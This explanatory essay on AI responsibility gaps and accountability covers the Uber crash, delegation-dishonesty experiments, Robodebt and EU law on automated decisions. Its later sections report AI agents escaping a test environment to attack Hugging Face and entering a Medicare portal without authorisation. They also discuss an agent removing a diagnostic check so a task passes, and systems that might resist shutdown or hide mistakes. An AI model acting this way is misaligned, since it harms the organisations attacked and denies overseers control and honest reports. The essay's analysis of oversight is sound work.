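John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that people should welcome some gaps. Some choices involve a serious moral loss whatever one does, such as choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. A doctor who makes the choice may feel guilty for years even if she chose well. People have long passed such decisions to others, who then carry the burden, but a machine could make the decision without suffering from it.

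This humane argument applies best when either choice is defensible and the loss is unavoidable. It is much weaker for the wrongly stopped benefit, because that loss was avoidable and the agency could have learned from it. An organisation that wants to escape criticism also has a reason to present an avoidable error as a tragic choice.

Even if a machine decided which patient got a hospital bed, it would not remove human responsibility completely. Someone has to decide whether it should give priority to the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first. That person makes the tragic choice once, as a policy, and may never meet the patients it affects. This spares the doctor at the bedside from making the choice, which may be worth a great deal, but whoever set the policy is still responsible for it.

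The replies leave the responsibility gap narrower than Matthias and Sparrow supposed. In most cases, someone chose to use the system, set its limits or decided how much testing was enough, and can deserve blame for doing so badly. Some harms may still be nobody's fault because everyone involved took every reasonable precaution. The people harmed need someone to explain what happened and repair the damage more than they need to know whether to call it a gap or an accident.

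### Many people who each did a little

People often use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, in which so many people contributed to a harm that nobody can tell who is responsible. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about government, where the problem can arise without any learning machine because dozens of officials may shape a policy and none of them decides it alone.

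Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty software, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and slow responses to complaints contributed. Nissenbaum lists three other obstacles to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and allowing companies to own software without being liable for it. All of them concern how people behave around computers, and they were already present with software written entirely by people.

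AI increases the number of people and organisations that contribute to an outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a self-driving car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems and another company that provides the machine learning. The car may also learn from data about other people's driving, and separate agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

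The two problems call for different responses. When many people each made a small mistake, responsibility is scattered, but a good investigation can uncover much of it. Investigators may learn, for example, that an engineer ignored a warning and a manager cut the time for testing. In a true gap, they could learn everything about the case and still find nobody who did wrong. An organisation that claims a gap when responsibility is only scattered gives itself an excuse not to investigate.

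One person's contribution to a harm can also be too small to punish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention pollution, where it would hardly make sense to hold each person legally liable for their share, although others can still criticise them for it. If twenty people each neglected a minor check on the benefit software, it may be that none of them deserves much blame, even if the combined result was disastrous.

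### When the nearest person takes the blame

Automation can also cause the opposite of a responsibility gap, in which one person gets more blame than she deserves. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, while the reputation of the system and its makers stays intact.

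A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard such a case can be to judge. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out where she was heading. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

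The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent needless braking, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, which left only 0.2 seconds to respond. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it.

The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. The Board found that the company had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop watching automation that usually works. It traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

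Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber criminally. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Vasquez was partly responsible, because watching the road was her job and the Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. However, she had to watch for rare failures, alone and for long periods, which people do badly even when they try. Uber chose that arrangement and was much better placed than she was to know its dangers. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe, the legal process relied on a narrow notion of control and so singled out the person in the car.

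The investigators found several parties at fault, so the case does not support the claim that autonomy leaves no one responsible. It does support the worry about crumple zones, because the operator's mistake was visible on video and fitted a familiar offence, while the company's mistakes were spread over many decisions about design, staffing and supervision.

### Responsibility felt and responsibility borne

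A person can be fully responsible for something and hardly feel it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. In a standard task, participants privately saw the result of a die roll, reported it, and were paid the reported number in US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

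The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results of the two studies were almost the same.

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
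| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to tell the machine explicitly to cheat. To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to tell the machine, for example, to report a 6 after a roll of 1, while a participant using the dial only had to express an interest in profit.

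The measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so someone who set it one notch away from that counted as a partial cheat. But changing the labels on the dial made little difference. Between a third and a half of those who cheated using the dial chose the most dishonest setting, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

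In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to either another person or a language model. In the die-roll task, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a second task, participants had to declare earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the earnings and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

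The agents themselves differed far more. When told to cheat fully at the die-roll task, human agents did so 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Human agents who refused gave up the chance of a bonus for following instructions. Three other language models also mostly complied in both tasks. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often.

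Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance with dishonest requests more than general reminders about honesty did. This safeguard is fragile because someone has to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a ban for it.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The results fit this explanation but do not directly confirm it. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. The experiments measured conduct, so a reduced sense of responsibility is an inference from how participants behaved.

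If the inference is right, it does not reveal a responsibility gap. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" has a good idea of what will follow and could have chosen otherwise, so she meets the conditions for blame even if she feels innocent. The same is largely true of a manager who tells an agent to close as many benefit claims as possible this month, if she can guess how the agent will do it.

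Her vagueness could still make it harder for others to prove what she intended. A written rule to refuse valid claims would be damning evidence, but a target for closing claims sounds like ordinary management. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, because a system can record its instructions.

### An agent with nothing to lose

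The refusals by human agents matter for a recent argument about delegation. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, starts with why an institution can trust its staff. An employee knows she could lose her job, licence or reputation if she misuses her authority, and this influences her before she acts. An AI agent has none of these to lose. Its operators can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but the people and organisations around it bear the consequences of its errors. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

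He gives the example of an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could complete the task by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that revealed the problem, but either change would hide evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist who knowingly did this would risk her career. An agent might predict the consequences just as well, but that alone wouldn't give it a stake in them.

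DeBardeleben also discusses an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He rejects some reports' description of the agents as having gone rogue, because they were still pursuing the objective people had given them. OpenAI had told them to attempt advanced attacks, weakened their tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. No person directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, but people had made the choices that allowed them. The incident therefore looks much more like a case of blame for deployment than a responsibility gap.

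One objection is that liability already solves the problem, because an autopilot doesn't need to fear punishment as long as its manufacturer does. DeBardeleben agrees that organisations should be liable, but points out that a penalty after the event does not stop an agent from removing a check. Fear of the penalty has to lead the organisation to set up controls beforehand, such as narrow permissions and a separate reviewer. His disagreement with the objection is therefore rather small, since both rely on the organisation and he mainly insists that it act early.

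Another objection is that future systems might care about their own continued operation or reputation, so the threat of a penalty would influence them. DeBardeleben doubts that anyone should want this. A system with a strong interest in keeping its authority might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes. Human employees also hide mistakes to protect their careers, but the danger is still a good reason not to give machines such an interest deliberately.

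Fear of consequences probably does less to keep people honest than the argument implies. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the human agents who refused to cheat gave up a possible bonus, even though they would have faced no penalty for cheating. Conscience, or something like it, seems to have restrained them. Developers can train a model to refuse in similar circumstances, and the effect of explicit bans suggests that a model's behaviour can change without fear of punishment.

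Training cannot easily copy the breadth of human restraint. An employee does not need a warning about each misdeed, because she knows that almost any serious misconduct could count against her if someone discovers it. The models in the experiments, by contrast, needed a ban on the specific kind of cheating. Better models may generalise further, and DeBardeleben offers no experiment comparing how reliably the two kinds of restraint work.

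His conclusion is nonetheless reasonable for agents that can change important systems: good behaviour in tests is not enough, and the people who deploy such an agent need a way to stop or reverse what it does. They are also the ones with something to lose, but managers have less reason to pay for those controls if they can expect the operator nearest the machine to take the blame.

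## How accountability for an automated decision works and where it breaks

Managers have more reason to pay for controls if someone outside their organisation can question them afterwards. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens set out a model of accountability that many researchers now use. In this model, an actor explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

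A forum can be a court, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a professional body. It may decide that the actor did nothing wrong and impose no consequences, but Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. An agency that publishes its error rates but never has to answer questions about them is transparent but not accountable.

Bovens also describes four ways to choose who answers when many people contributed to an outcome. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member of the group, or each person according to what they did. The last is the fairest but needs the most evidence. If nobody can establish who did what, the forum has to hold the organisation or its head to account instead.

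### What a forum needs at each step

Suppose the woman who lost her home after software wrongly stopped her benefit now makes a complaint. Each step in Bovens's model depends on something the agency must have arranged beforehand.

| Step | What the agency must supply | How automation can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to answer | A named owner with the power to change the system | Staff create agents that nobody registers, or an agent acts through other companies' systems. |
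| The owner explains | Records of the data, the software version and the reasons for the decision | Nobody kept the records, or nobody can tell why the model gave that result. |
| The forum asks questions | Access to the records, and to people who understand them | A contractor holds the records and treats them as trade secrets. |
| The forum judges | A standard to judge by, and time to apply it | The system makes thousands more decisions before anyone rules on the first. |
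| Consequences follow | A remedy for the claimant and a way to correct other cases | Nobody can reverse the action, or only the person who complained gets a remedy. |

The speed of automated decisions is a particular problem for forums that deal with individual complaints. If software makes 1,000 decisions a day and a tribunal takes three months to rule on the first appeal, the software will have made about 90,000 more decisions by then. The ruling protects the people affected by those decisions only if someone applies it to their cases too.

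Even if a model is too opaque for anyone to explain why it scored one claim so low, the head of the agency can still explain why she bought it, how her staff tested it and what error rate she accepted. These explanations may be enough for a parliamentary committee, but not for a claimant who wants to appeal.

Automation can also make accountability easier. An official may not remember why he refused a claim two years ago, but software can record every input and rerun the case with one fact changed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, makes this argument about discrimination, which is hard to prove when the only evidence is what a person says about his motives. The paper adds that automation helps only if the law requires organisations to keep the data and let others examine it.

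### Three frameworks for auditing AI

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice it recommends, GAO lists questions for the agency and procedures for an auditor. For example, an agency should document the results of its monitoring and any corrections it made, so that an auditor can check both.

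The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary guide for any organisation. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, put roles in writing and have executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. It also recommends giving users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

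In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a third approach, in which a company's own auditors examine a system before launch, as engineers do in aerospace. The auditors first define the system's purpose and likely harms, then map who is building it and whom it affects. They collect documents about the data and the model, test the system, and finally weigh the risks and write a plan to reduce them. Throughout, they keep a file that shows who decided what.

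| | Who examines the system | When | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Auditors, often from outside the agency | At any stage, including after deployment | Auditors report and recommend changes. |
| NIST | The organisation itself, with outside reviewers where useful | Throughout the system's life | The organisation decides. |
| Raji and colleagues | The company's own auditors | Mainly before launch | The company can delay, change or abandon the product. |

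Internal auditors can see training data and code that a company would not show to outsiders, and they can act before anyone suffers harm. But the company pays them and may ignore or suppress their findings. Raji and colleagues recognised this and proposed internal audits to supplement external ones.

All three frameworks are mainly about producing evidence and explanations. GAO comes closest to providing a forum, because its auditors report to Congress, but they cannot order an agency to compensate anyone. An organisation could follow all of NIST's advice on records and still never face hard questions from anyone outside it. The later steps in Bovens's model therefore depend on courts, regulators and legislatures.

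### Tracing an agent's actions

These frameworks date from a time when most AI systems gave a result to a person who then acted on it. An agent acts on other organisations' systems, so the first difficulty may be finding out whose agent it was. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers that would link an agent to its user or developer. An organisation whose systems the agent acted on could use the identifier to ask for an explanation or report harm. This helps only if agents carry identifiers and other systems check them, and an agent that exceeds its permissions may well not carry one.

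Governments have concentrated on naming a responsible person. Singapore asked organisations, in a January 2026 framework for AI agents, to limit what agents can do and to assign responsibility for them to people. Services Australia, which pays benefits, has an accountable official for AI, a general manager who oversees its high-risk uses (*Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, 2025). Official Australian guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, advises organisations to appoint a named executive accountable for risks from malicious actors using AI and from the organisation's own use of it. Those two categories do not cover an outside agent that causes trouble by accident.

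Practitioners say many companies do not know which agents they have. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who oversee AI in companies and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by employees who were not programmers. Almost all the interviewees wanted to start with a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card describing each agent's abilities and permissions, and a map of the tools and other agents it can reach.

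One interviewee from health care described how an employee with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who has no such access. Because the agent runs with its creator's permissions, the colleague can get patient data through it. If the log records only the creator's account, investigators will identify the wrong person. The practitioners therefore wanted records of who was using the agent, how the agent had identified itself and which permissions were active at the time.

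In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents' decisions, and 80.2% said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a rule. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, so the company benefits if others decide they need registers and cards. They recorded what practitioners want and did not test whether these tools help anyone find the cause of a failure.

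Many of the practitioners valued "decision traces" more than ordinary logs. A log records the agent's inputs and outputs, while a trace also includes its written reasoning and tool use. The record of tool use is good evidence of what the agent did, but the written reasoning is weaker evidence of why. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

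An investigator also needs a record that the agent could not have edited. DeBardeleben argues that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. In his example of the failed physics simulation, a separate system could record that the agent had removed a diagnostic check. He would match these precautions to what an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo, so a tool that only summarises logs would need few.

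### Robodebt

Good records do not help if the people who hold them refuse to act on them. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government department now called Services Australia ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported on it in 2023.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records usually show earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme's software divided the total evenly between fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits.

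Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. She then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in total. Averaging this over all 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in each one, including the 13 when she was on benefits and reported no income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, her entitlement for each of those 13 fortnights falls by $450. She gets a demand for $5,850, although she reported everything correctly.

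Officials had compared tax and welfare records for years, and had sometimes averaged earnings. But they had usually investigated a mismatch before claiming a debt, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The new system removed most of this investigation. The department had pursued about 20,000 cases a year, and by late 2016 it was reportedly sending about 20,000 letters a week.

The person who received the letter now had to prove the department wrong, often with payslips from several years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find the payslips, the software used the average. Early letters left out the number of the helpline for such cases. Some people had moved house and first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

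The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to figures the Federal Court accepted in 2021. Some may have owed money, but the average was not proof that they did. Two mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after learning of debts.

Almost every element of Bovens's model existed on paper. One department was responsible for welfare policy and another ran the scheme, so there were actors who could answer for it. They also had the most important evidence, because in late 2014, before the scheme began, the policy department's lawyers had advised that averaging in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention the legal problem.

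The forums failed for different reasons. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averages did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the department complied in individual cases and kept using averages in the rest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in 2017 on poor communication and unfair treatment but did not rule on whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials did not have it finalised.

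The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, a recipient with a legal aid lawyer, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging could not support her debt. The next year it promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based on averages. It settled a class action for a further A$112 million and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that officials had acted dishonestly to hide its lack of a legal basis. It also criticised the ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks as ineffective. It recommended that agencies tell people when they use automated decisions, explain them in plain language, provide a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also recommended that a separate body monitor and audit such systems.

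Individual officials faced consequences late, if at all. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but the code allows no penalty for people who have left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. The chief executive of Services Australia said in 2024 that the agency was still learning from the scheme and now tests ideas early with the public, according to The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates*. The article includes no independent check of that claim.

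A clerk could have done the division by hand, and anyone who saw the rule could have understood it, so better explanations of the software would hardly have helped. The software mattered because it let the department apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without paying staff to check each case.

### An AI agent on a Medicare portal

Services Australia also runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Its task was to research medical spending. Reports date the access to either 18 or 19 June because it happened early in the morning in Australia, when it was still the previous day in California.

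For weeks, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare incident. The company was reviewing old test and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article is based on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts that the government released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

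OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the problem, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, and took the portal offline.

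The news then moved slowly through the government. The agency briefed its minister's advisers on 17 September. A written briefing the next day stated that the impact was low and that the incident had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

In the documents, the prospect of questioning also led officials to want to share information within government and control what the public heard. One of the minister's staff suggested telling the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

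Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he considered OpenAI's delay far too long, while his deputy called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI's review had found that the agent accessed aggregated health statistics and internal file names.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. The company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He added that the company had learned that it should give notice even with partial information. Asked why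 nobody had contacted ministers, he replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI had most of the evidence and, at the time, decided for itself whether to share it. Services Australia searched its own records to check that the agent had done no more than the email described, but it started only because OpenAI had told it where to look.

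By October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, with AI models doing much of the reading, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Logs are therefore of limited use unless a person or a machine examines them soon after the event. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, and that this had allowed it to report a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

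OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI made this statement after Reuters exposed a different incident that the company had not disclosed.

### The Australian government's response

The government also ordered a review of its own response. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) covers reporting duties, communication between agencies and whether existing offences and penalties are sufficient. The department carried out the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose slow handling of the email was under review. The agencies' involvement brought useful knowledge but made the review less independent than a Royal Commission.

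On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, and promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). But the recommendation itself is only to "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

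The review also suggested a new offence for a company that develops an AI model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company would be accountable for its precautions even if nobody there chose what the agent did. The government has not published the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. His deputy said the report showed that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

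OpenAI does not appear to face a penalty. Federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Head Topics compiles other outlets' reports, so this needs better confirmation. It also reports that companies that notify the authorities promptly will probably receive some protection from penalties. That protection would be sensible when the company alone knows what happened, since harsh penalties for reported incidents would discourage reporting. The penalty for staying silent would need to be heavier than the penalty for an incident the company reports.

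### Comparing the two cases

Services Australia's predecessor caused the harm in Robodebt. In the 2026 case, Services Australia was the victim, but it still had to answer for its slow response.

| | Robodebt | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | About five years from the first legal warning to the concession in court | 83 days from the access to OpenAI's email, then 14 days until the public announcement |
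| Evidence | Officials held legal advice that they did not disclose, while recipients had to find old payslips. | OpenAI held most of it and chose when to share it. |
| Forum | A tribunal, an ombudsman, the Federal Court and finally a Royal Commission | A parliamentary committee and a review by government agencies |
| Remedy | Refunds, two settlements, and findings against individual officials | An apology, faster reporting by OpenAI, and a promise of new laws |

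The Medicare case moved much faster than Robodebt, but it was also much easier to resolve. Nobody lost money, and OpenAI had little reason to dispute what happened. Australia's government could be frank about a foreign company's mistake with little political risk, while in Robodebt it would have had to admit that its own budget savings were unlawful. Fast disclosure of a minor incident does not show how a company would behave if its agent caused serious harm.

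Autonomy contributed to part of the delay in only one of the cases, OpenAI's. No person at OpenAI decided to enter the portal, so no one had a reason to report the entry until the review found it, which accounts for up to 54 of the 83 days. For at least 29 days, people at OpenAI knew about the entry and had not yet told Services Australia. In Robodebt, officials had the legal warning before the first letter went out.

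The cases also differ in who could report the problem. Hundreds of thousands of people received Robodebt letters, and although they lacked power, they knew that something had happened to them. Many complained, went to the tribunal or spoke to journalists. The Medicare portal's operator did not know that anything had happened, so accountability could begin only if the company with the most to lose from reporting the problem did so.

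## What the law requires of human oversight and who is liable

Australia is still drafting its rules for AI companies, but the European Union has two laws that bear on cases like the wrongly stopped benefit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, restricts decisions made without human involvement. The AI Act, passed in 2024, will require organisations to have people oversee certain systems. Both laws are based on the assumption that involving a person protects the people affected by a decision. If reviewers miss most errors, requiring their involvement might do little more than determine who is blamed.

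### Decisions that no person takes part in

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), set out three conditions for this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

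The court treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A benefits agency could therefore automate refusals if a statute allowed it and gave claimants those rights.

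European data protection authorities said in guidance adopted in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. For an employee's involvement to count, she must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she must consider all the relevant data.

Uber drivers have tested this standard in court. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how drivers used their GDPR right of access to defend their rights at work. Some had lost access to the app after Uber's software detected signs of fraud, and Uber argued that its staff had reviewed their cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so the dismissals counted as automated decisions.

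This test concerns how the employee works, not how many errors she catches. If she read every file carefully but missed most of the errors, Article 22 would still not apply to the decision.

### When a score is already a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. The woman asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

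The court disagreed because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected her before anyone at the bank looked at her application. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it. It left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

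This conclusion depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog commentary, 2023). The same score would probably not count as a decision if banks treated it as one consideration among many. So a scoring company's legal duties can depend on how other companies use its scores, which it may know little about.

The ruling matters for agencies that use software to advise officials. If officials almost always refuse the claims that software marks as weak, the mark may count as the decision even though an official signs every letter. It is unclear how much reliance counts as "strongly". Police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit cited in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This rate alone does not prove that the officers gave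 up their own judgement. A court would learn more from the cases in which other evidence contradicted the system.

### What an explanation has to contain

To contest an automated decision, a person needs to know how it was made. The CJEU ruled on this in 2025 after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how.

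Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it could be more useful to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For a benefit claim, the explanation might be that the software would have approved it if the recorded savings had been £2,000 lower. A claimant who knows the recorded figure is wrong can then correct it.

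A company cannot refuse to explain just because the information includes trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An explanation of this kind is good at revealing errors in the data but poor at showing that the rule applied to the data was itself wrong. For example, someone who received a Robodebt letter could have learned that they would have owed nothing if their annual earnings had been lower, but not that calculating the debt by averaging those earnings was unlawful.

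These rules could change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early draft by the member states' governments appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network.

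The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists many amendments but none to Article 22. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and negotiations will start after that (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the negotiations finish.

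### The AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many of those used to decide who gets a public benefit, a loan or a job. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can:

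- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

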